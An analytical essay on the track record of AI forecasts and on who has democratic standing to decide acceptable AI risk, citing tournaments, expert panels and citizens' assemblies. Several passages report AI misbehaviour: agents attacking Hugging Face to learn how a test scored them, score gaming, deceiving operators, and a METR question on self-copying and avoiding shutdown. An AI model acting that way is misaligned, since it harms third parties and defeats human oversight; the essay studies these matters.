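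Geoffrey Hinton made his best-known mistake in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecast as missed, and Hinton has since said that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but Hinton, who knew much less about hospitals than about neural networks, misjudged the job, which also includes advising other doctors and taking responsibility for a diagnosis.

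Only one of the five forecasts settled in the same ledger by September 2026 had come true. Among the failures was Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. But five is a tiny sample, and the ledger is designed to track the loudest predictions, which are probably not the best ones.

Critics of AI warnings often bring up GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that is primitive by today's standards. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was one of the model's creators. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

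The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm but hardly a failed forecast, since OpenAI had said that misuse was possible and had given itself nine months to look for it. Criminals later used much better models for fraud, but that doesn't make the warning a success either. OpenAI gave no probability or date, so almost any outcome would have been compatible with its concern.

### Progress that came sooner than expected

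Since about 2021 most forecasters have made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on several tests. They expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, by the middle of 2022, but it scored 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the second year of the forecasting contest machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

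Researchers' forecasts have moved much earlier. Field cites an early AI Impacts survey in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. In the group's 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. Neither forecast can be checked yet, but the surveys also covered particular milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 32 of the early predictions with events up to 2023 and judged them "just right".

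That verdict has not lasted. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would have an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. In 2025 a panel of experts gave a 60% probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of this happening that year. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was produced with AI.

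Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions, and his own, with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the company heads expected within six months took between six and eighteen. Anyone who dismissed them as salesmen would have been more wrong about AI's abilities than someone who believed them and allowed for delays.

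Ramez Naam does not accept this score. He thinks that tests exaggerate what AI can do at work, and in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) he compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Both are measured by the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes successfully 80% of the time. The length projected from test results was 33 times the length OpenAI recorded in its own work. The length forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, was 111 times OpenAI's figure.

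Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario more generously. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Both assessments can be roughly right, because a model can pass a test well before it can handle the messier work of a real job, a difference that Hinton's prediction about radiologists overlooked.

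The people who were right may not have had good reasons. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that hardly anyone foresaw how far neural networks would go after 2012. One of the few who did was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but his other predictions were so confident and precise that Aaronson doubted there could be a sound method behind them. If thousands of people make bold predictions, some will be right by luck, and those are the ones people will remember.

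### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to compare forecasters' records with their views on extinction began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. From June to October, they answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning.

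The organizers could not pay people for correctly predicting the end of the world, so for the long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, on the theory that careful thinkers would converge on the truth. They also rewarded participants for writing explanations that persuaded others.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while superforecasters' was 0.38%. Four months of paid argument brought the two sides no closer. The researchers suspect that people look mainly for evidence that confirms their views when they face no prospect of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which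 fits that suspicion.

The experts were not a random sample, either. Readers commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. About half the experts dropped out before the end.

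By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), shows that forecasters were badly wrong on one about AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so each forecast's Brier score is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability it gave.

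| Forecaster | Probability given | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² | 0.95 |
| Experts | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² | 0.84 |
| Someone who tossed a coin | 50% | (0.5 − 1)² | 0.25 |

Both groups did far worse than the coin. They had confidently predicted that the AI systems would fail, and if they had been right, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007. One bad result can be bad luck, since something with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, but the same thing happened on three other AI tests. Across the four, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. A single misjudgment about language models could have produced all four errors, so they don't count as independent. They were still large errors, though the experts' were smaller.

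The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate every new technology. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

The institute found no significant relationship between how accurate people were on these questions and how likely they thought extinction was. A track record of this length therefore can't settle whom to believe about the risk.

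### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started putting regular questions to a larger group that includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. The first forecasts, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), were much more cautious than laboratory leaders' public warnings. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both expected AI to matter somewhat more by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

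One forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR announced that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

In May and June the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and if it progresses rapidly. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the figures without either assumption.

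| Assumed progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is far higher than any of these. He put the chance that everyone dies by about 2036 at more than 10%. The panel's median expert put the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at 2%, though that is a smaller disaster with fourteen more years to happen. Even assuming rapid progress, the median estimate for 2050 was only 5%. Hubinger may know things that the panel doesn't, but people who hear his estimate should also know that a large group of specialists gave much lower ones a few months earlier.

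### From right about capability to right about catastrophe

Alarmed researchers can fairly say that they have been closer to the truth about AI's abilities than the people who told everyone to relax, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are probably right about catastrophe too.

This argument has some merit, because many low estimates of the danger assume slow progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100 when told to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The 2026 panel's estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. By their own reasoning, people who expected slow progress and have changed their minds should therefore raise their estimates of the danger.

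But they should raise their estimates only as far as that reasoning supports. A panel member who moves from the slow world to the rapid one raises her estimate for 2050 from 1% to 5%. A mathematics olympiad result is no reason to raise it further to 25%, because ability is only the first of the five steps to extinction set out earlier.

In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's progress in which he predicted that agents would follow chatbots, and that groups of agents working together would come next. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the story's technical forecasts held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. Nardo, who shares many of Kokotajlo's worries, argues that politics and economics will increasingly decide how AI turns out, so a reputation built on extrapolating technical progress will count for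 less.

### Why survival hardly settles anything

Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction within a decade a 10% chance and another gives it 0.4%. Ten years pass and everybody is still alive. It would be natural to say that the first forecaster was wrong, but she had said that survival was 90% likely. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{survival} \mid \text{the first is right})}{P(\text{survival} \mid \text{the second is right})} = \frac{0.90}{0.996} \approx 0.90$$

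A listener who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now give the first a 47% chance of being right instead of 50%. The second has a better Brier score, 0.00002 against 0.01, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence. If both repeated their forecasts every decade and humanity survived for two hundred years, the listener should still give the first about a 12% chance of having been right.

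Extinction would be much more informative, favouring the first forecaster by 25 to 1. But nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so anyone who checks them will find that humanity survived.

So "they have been predicting doom for years and we're still here" is a weak reply to someone who said 10%, but a strong one to someone who said 90% by a date that has passed, because that person gave survival only one chance in ten.

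### Are the numbers worth having?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard these probabilities altogether. They say a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic. She can count how often similar things have happened, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar to extinction by AI ever has. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts indicate how often to expect a large one, but AI has no comparable theory. Otherwise she has to ask people to trust her judgment, and the usual reason to trust it is her track record.

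Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a track record can help here. A record of calling elections correctly is no reason to believe a forecaster who says aliens will land next year. Scoring rules also barely penalize people who exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a probability below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which was better using one common scoring rule, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

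That striking example concerns risks far below 1%, and a forecast of 10% is much easier to test. If a forecaster gave 10% to each of 44 unrelated events and none of them happened, she would almost certainly be exaggerating, because the chance of that is only about 1% if her figures are right. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way, because there is no comparable set of events to score, and a better scoring rule wouldn't provide one.

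They also argue on political grounds that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do, and that a number nobody can explain is not a reason. They place the burden of proof on those who want the restrictions, and prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies that people who refuse to give a number usually have one in mind. The word "negligible" implies a rough number, but different readers will take it to mean very different probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is itself a forecast about extinction, and one can ask how large an increase they expect.

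The same reply supports giving numbers to events with few precedents. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, published commentary ranged from calling an invasion a distinct possibility to denying that it would happen. Metaculus forecasters put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Readers could see how worried the forecasters were and that their worry was growing.

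But the Ukrainian example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Troops were gathering at the border, fresh evidence arrived every day, and within weeks everyone could see who had been right. A bare 10% estimate for 2036 has no similar flow of evidence to support it, and it can't be checked within weeks.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because people can score them and learn whose judgment to trust. The hope is that enough of these forecasts will eventually discredit one side of the argument about extinction. To find out which forecasts would do so, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people, half of them very worried and half not, to find the questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the other.

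The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the best question for narrowing the gap between the two sides was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It estimates that learning the answer would close the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty. People who disagree this deeply can evidently see the same events over a few years and still keep most of their disagreement.

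### Which warnings were specific enough to count

A warning earns credit if it could have turned out false and less worried people would not have made the same prediction. By that standard, the one-sentence statement of 2023 earns none, because no event short of extinction would be evidence for or against calling the risk a priority. Amodei's remark that a swarm of agents "could be capable" of taking over the internet within a year earns little.

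*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues, described how a system that learns by pursuing a score may get that score in ways its designers never intended. Its examples included an imaginary cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it. This warning has held up well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR found that they did so mainly to learn how a test was scoring them. The paper would look mistaken if AI agents had become as capable as they now are without behaving like this.

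Sceptics can answer that foreseeing this took no special insight, because students game exams and security engineers have long expected confined programs to escape. That is partly fair, but many respondents to Field's survey thought that future AI would be a controllable tool with no goals of its own, and the July attack is harder to reconcile with their view than with the 2016 paper. Hardly anyone on either side published a probability for such an attack beforehand, so nobody can calculate how much credit each side deserves. The attack is some evidence about the goals that AI systems pursue, but hardly any about how the public and governments would respond to a disaster.

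Kokotajlo's scenarios also count as part of the track record, including the parts he got wrong, because he made dated claims that other people could check. Hinton's remark about radiologists counts against him for the same reason. Hubinger's figure has a probability and a date, which is more than most warnings have, but the calculation above shows that people will learn little from it in 2036.

He and other alarmed researchers could be scored much sooner on forecasts of smaller disasters. The institute's panel has already estimated the odds of one, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. A researcher who thinks the panel is too calm could publish a higher figure for the same event and date, and the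 public would have a result within about five years.

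## Democratic standing: who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose Hubinger published forecasts of smaller disasters, they proved accurate, and by 2031 nearly everyone accepted his 10%. Congress would still have to decide what to do. Someone who says "the chance of extinction is 10%, so development must stop" is also assuming that stopping would lower the chance, which depends partly on whether developers in other countries stop too. They are assuming as well that the reduction is worth what people would lose by waiting, and that whoever orders the halt has the right to do so.

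### Knowing better and having the right to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not by itself give someone the right to rule them. He is responding to an argument, going back to Plato, that political questions have better and worse answers, and that the people who know those answers best should therefore rule. Estlund accepts that some people know better, but asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a surgeon who knows far better than her patient that he needs an operation still has no right to operate on him against his will.

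Governments enforce their decisions on people who disagree. Estlund thinks this requires a justification that no one with a reasonable point of view would reject, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. In the dispute over AI, for example, a government of experts chosen by Yudkowsky would look very different from one chosen by Narayanan and Kapoor.

Estlund argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to produce better decisions than chance would. So a legislature that refused to listen to anyone who had studied AI would weaken its own claim to be obeyed.

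Researchers don't need a democratic mandate to issue a warning, just as nobody needs permission to shout "fire". But Estlund's challenge applies to the companies at least as much as to their critics. If executives believe their product has a 10% chance of killing everyone and keep building it, they are making a decision for billions of people who never agreed to it. The law may permit this, but the executives' expertise doesn't give them the right to do it.

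### One probability, opposite policies

The same probability can support opposite policies. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster if development continues, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the share of the risk that a delay would remove, and *C* the cost of the delay. If only expected losses matter, delay is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when *p* is above this threshold:

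$$p^* = \frac{C}{e \times L}$$

This example involves a one-year delay, with both kinds of loss measured in deaths. The delay causes deaths because patients wait a year longer for cures that AI would have helped to find. The figures are invented, and the probability of disaster is 10% in every row.

| Deaths in the disaster | Share of the risk that delay removes | Deaths caused by delay | Threshold | Better policy at 10% |
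|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Half | 20,000 | 4% | Delay |
| 1 million | Half | 200,000 | 40% | Continue |
| 8 billion | Half | 200,000 | 0.005% | Delay |
| 8 billion | One ten-thousandth | 200,000 | 25% | Continue |

Halving a 10% chance of a million deaths saves 50,000 lives on average. That justifies a delay that causes 20,000 deaths but not one that causes 200,000. If the disaster would kill everyone, the same reduction saves 400 million lives on average, and even a very small probability of disaster seems enough to justify delay.

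As the last row shows, a delay may remove hardly any of the risk when one company or country pauses and its rivals carry on. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests that this worry is realistic. A delay could even increase the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

AI researchers can help estimate *p*, and people who understand governments and markets can help estimate *e*. But the table contains value judgments that neither group has a special right to make. Every death is weighted equally, and people who would otherwise have been born later are left out, although including them would make extinction a far greater loss. The table also treats a small chance of losing everyone as equivalent to a certain loss of fewer people, which many would reject. And a 70-year-old with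 cancer may reasonably want to take a gamble that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse.

### How values enter before policy begins

In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that researchers can't supply a purely factual probability and leave all the values to the public. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when there is enough to accept it. Rudner thought that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Wrongly accepting a hypothesis and wrongly rejecting it harm people differently, and philosophers call the danger of either mistake inductive risk.

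Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They could report the probability that a drug is safe, for example, and let the doctor decide whether to prescribe it. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the evidence supports that figure.

Heather Douglas strengthens the argument by looking at the choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. In "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), she describes a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours, and others later re-examined the same slides and got different counts. Some slides were borderline. Counting them as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while counting them as healthy makes it more likely that people will be left exposed to a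 poison.

People who evaluate AI models face similar choices. Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts to find out how often an agent deceives its operators. In 20 the agent plainly lies, and in another 60 it may have lied or just been confused. The rate of deception is 2% if she leaves out the doubtful cases and 8% if she includes them. Anyone who uses her figure to forecast a catastrophe relies on that choice, probably without knowing she made it.

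Douglas thinks values may help determine how much evidence is enough but may never take the place of evidence. The evaluator may count doubtful cases as deception because she thinks a missed warning is worse than a false alarm, but she may not raise the figure to get Congress to act. If she counts the doubtful cases, she should publish the rates with and without them, so that people who weigh the errors differently can use the other rate.

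### Advocates, arbiters and honest brokers

Scientists also have to decide what kind of help to offer. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles, using the example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. An issue advocate recommends one restaurant. A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, such as which restaurants are nearby. An honest broker of policy alternatives provides a guide to all the options and lets the visitor choose. A pure scientist explains something about nutrition and takes no interest in where the visitor goes.

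Most of the best-known speakers in September 2026 were issue advocates. Coxon suggested a temporary ban, Amodei wanted a slower pace, and the Royal Society mathematicians asked for a declaration of emergency. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also called on the US government to support an international slowdown, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026).

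Hubinger came close to acting as a science arbiter when his post gave a probability without recommending a policy, but no decision-maker had asked him for it. METR fits that role better because it answers agreed questions about what happened or how fast models are improving. Artem Dinaburg also acted as an arbiter when he explained the security failures and declined to predict the future.

Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which scientists present a political preference as though the science required it. Coxon and Amodei stated their preferences openly, but anyone who says the evidence "demands" a ban is hiding a judgment about what the ban is worth.

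None of these speakers was an honest broker. An honest broker, whether a person or a panel, would have set out several policies, including Amodei's slower pace, the Sanders–Casar ban and Trump's race with China, and explained what each would probably do to the risk, to medicine and to the balance of power. The private Senate briefing could have been a chance to do this, but Hinton had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which Tegmark's institute had organized. Honest brokering usually takes a group whose members disagree. The Office of Technology Assessment did similar work for Congress, which stopped funding it in 1995.

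People who all want to avoid extinction can still disagree about how much to give up to reduce the risk. Some researchers would say that this shared goal makes brokers unnecessary, as it does in Pielke's example of a tornado approaching a building. Everyone inside wants to survive, so they only need an expert to tell them whether it will hit. But going down to the basement takes only a few minutes, whereas slowing AI might mean that some people miss out on a cure and, if Trump is right about the race, that the United States loses its lead over China.

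### What the sheep farmers knew

The public can contribute facts as well as values to decisions about risk. The sociologist Brian Wynne's work on Cumbrian sheep farmers, including "Misunderstood Misunderstanding" (1992), shows that the farmers knew relevant facts that the government's scientists did not.

In June 1986, the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the contaminated area. Its scientists expected the radioactive caesium to fall to safe levels within about three weeks. They had relied on research into clay soils, which hold caesium so tightly that plants take up little of it. But the hills had acidic, peaty soil, where the grass kept taking up caesium and the sheep kept eating the grass. The last restrictions in Cumbria ended in 2012.

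The scientists also tested whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce the contamination, and they fenced sheep into small plots to measure the effect. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason, without acknowledging the farmers' warning.

AI developers can make the same kind of mistake. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong because he knew less about the job than the people doing it. Hospital managers and power-station operators may likewise know better than any alignment researcher how long they could keep working if they had to switch off their AI systems. An extinction claim depends partly on how people would respond, so this knowledge is relevant to judging it.

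However, Wynne's study doesn't show that the average citizen knows more than the experts. The farmers knew these things because they had spent their lives working with the sheep, and a Londoner chosen at random would not have known them.

### Resembling the public and answering to it

People who complain that AI researchers are unrepresentative may mean that the researchers differ from the public in background and opinions, or that the public cannot remove them or otherwise hold them to account. Political theorists have distinguished these two senses of representation since Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Five hundred Americans chosen at random resemble the country, but nobody can vote them out. Voters can replace their senators, even though senators are older and richer than most of them. The staff of AI companies do not resemble the public very closely, and they are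 not accountable to it.

Three recent comparisons show how much AI experts differ from the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups in the United States. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared German citizens with academics, most of them also in Germany. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their worldwide survey of AI researchers with earlier polls of the British public.

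| Comparison | How the public sample was drawn | How the expert sample was drawn |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 5,410 US adults on a standing panel recruited from random home addresses | 1,013 people who had published or presented at any of 21 AI conferences, out of 7,933 emailed |
| Brauner and colleagues | 1,100 people on a commercial panel, matched to the German population by age, gender, social status and region | 119 people, out of about 450 reached through personal contacts, published addresses and referrals |
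| O’Donovan and colleagues | National surveys of the British public from 2023 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, out of 99,516 picked at random and invited |

The expert samples are weaker than the public ones. Pew Research Center, which ran the American surveys, could adjust the public's answers to match the population, but it left the experts' answers unadjusted because nobody knows the make-up of the AI profession. In the German study, 11 of the 119 people counted as experts said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

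Men made up 78% of the experts in the German sample and 81% in O'Donovan's. Too few Black or Hispanic experts answered the American survey for McClain and colleagues to report their views separately.

The experts were also much more optimistic than the public. In the American surveys, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, and 76% of experts and 24% of the public thought it would benefit them personally. In O'Donovan's comparison, 9% of researchers and 28% of the British public thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

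The shortage of women explains only a little of this optimism. Among the American experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half the respondents had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still nearly three times the public's. Hiring a workforce that matched the country's demographics would therefore probably leave most of the gap between experts and the public, which may have more to do with what AI experts know, what they earn or why they chose the field.

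Experts and the public agreed about some things. Around six in ten American adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

The German study comes closest to measuring how people trade risk against benefit. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do, scoring how likely, risky, useful and desirable each development was. Brauner and colleagues then calculated how strongly a person's ratings of risk and benefit predicted their overall opinion. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts, but only twice as much for the public.

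Suppose an expert and a member of the public both come to see AI as 50 points riskier and 20 points more useful, on a scale from −100 to +100. On the study's figures, the typical expert's overall opinion would rise by about 3 points, while the typical citizen's would fall by about 4. The data are correlational, so they don't show how people actually reach decisions, and the expert sample is small. Still, they are a reason not to assume that everyone else would accept the same trade-offs as experts.

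The Germans rated it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control. So researchers like Coxon and Hubinger are unusual among experts partly because their fears are closer to the public's. Lawmakers who deferred to the typical expert in these surveys would probably worry less. All three surveys were finished before this year's attacks and resignations, so they can't show what either group thinks now.

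### Asking a small version of the public

Polls record the opinions of people who may have spent very little time on the question. In a citizens' assembly, organisers pick members by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population, then give them evidence and several days to agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but organisers survey members privately instead of asking them for joint recommendations.

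EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that a university centre in Lausanne and the University of Geneva organised in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people at random addresses. Of the 734 who filled in a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend. From these volunteers, a weighted draw selected 40 people, balanced by age, sex, education and politics. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents, but the draw more than corrected for this.

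The members heard from experts and two national politicians, then agreed on 20 non-binding proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

The members did not choose loss of control as one of their five issues, although 63% of the 734 respondents had said they were very concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. They did write in their preamble that people should limit the ability of AI systems to make decisions autonomously. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI safety will not come up in most assemblies unless organisers make sure it does.

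Other exercises have asked narrower questions. From September to December 2024, a jury of 24 people representative of Ireland's population considered AI in healthcare and made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in an online deliberative poll on AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action.

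Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners in that poll. Its guiding questions, listed in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. These are sensible questions for a company to ask its customers, but they presuppose that companies will build the agents.

Governments have been slower to use such methods for AI. An Irish parliamentary committee called for a national citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A University of Edinburgh report recommends that Britain make such an assembly permanent (*Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

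California used a different design this year, inviting every resident to contribute online. Participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The governor's office said the results would help guide policy (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)). But people chose whether to take part, so the participants may not resemble Californians as a whole.

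AI companies have run their own public consultations, but these are voluntary, and a company can stop them whenever it likes. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Anthropic collected principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained a model on them, which was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts, wrote the new principles for Claude that Anthropic published this January.

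### Ignorance, biased briefings and missing people

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that most voters know too little about politics to exercise power over others competently. This worry is more serious than usual with AI. Even if deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgment, people can judge badly when they have the facts wrong. For example, a majority that wrongly believes operators can always switch an AI off may accept a danger it would have rejected had it known the truth.

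Assemblies partly answer this objection, because their members have time to learn. Organisers could also ask members what precautions they would want if the chance of catastrophe were 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and what they would give up to get them, instead of asking them to estimate the probability. Legislators could then compare the resulting thresholds with the experts' latest estimates. The members would still need to know what each precaution would achieve, and experts disagree about that too.

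So a lot depends on who briefs the members. In the Swiss assembly, a professor at the centre that organized it gave the main briefing. One of the 20 proposals asks for long-term funding for AI research and names the centre's own university among the examples. Members may well have wanted this anyway, and they rated the organisers' neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people who are new to a subject can't easily notice which arguments a speaker has left out. Members also viewed AI more favourably after the four days, and the choice of speaker may explain part of the change, as with Soares's audience at Harvard.

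Stanford had academics and civil society groups check its briefing materials for balance. In an earlier poll on Colorado's AI law, it compared 254 participants with 340 people who had not deliberated, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. That comparison can show whether taking part changed opinions, but not whether a different briefing would have changed them in another direction. Organisers could test this by dividing an assembly at random and briefing each half differently before bringing everyone together.

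Even a perfectly run Swiss or American assembly leaves out most of the people at risk. A decision in Washington could affect Kenyans as much as Californians, but Kenyans have no vote there. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make deliberation by citizens worldwide central to international AI governance. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes a worldwide consultation through chatbots, then live online discussions, and finally national assemblies that lead to a global one.

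Landemore concedes that the first stage might reach an unrepresentative part of humanity and that chatbots might distort what people told them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. The companies would also be running a consultation about their own future. She accepts these defects because she thinks a full global process may take too long. She compares the resulting document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

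People who have not been born can't attend an assembly. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, and they favoured more far-sighted policies than residents who spoke for the present. This approach makes future people harder to forget, but they can't correct anyone who speaks for them badly. An assembly held too early may also do harm. The Effective Altruism Forum post imagines that a world climate assembly in the early 1970s dismissed climate change as a long-term problem, and that politicians cited its verdict for decades.

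### What a representative body can settle

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, another post on that forum, argues that assemblies can say what a society values and how much risk it will bear. They can also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether officials kept to those limits. But they are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share widely.

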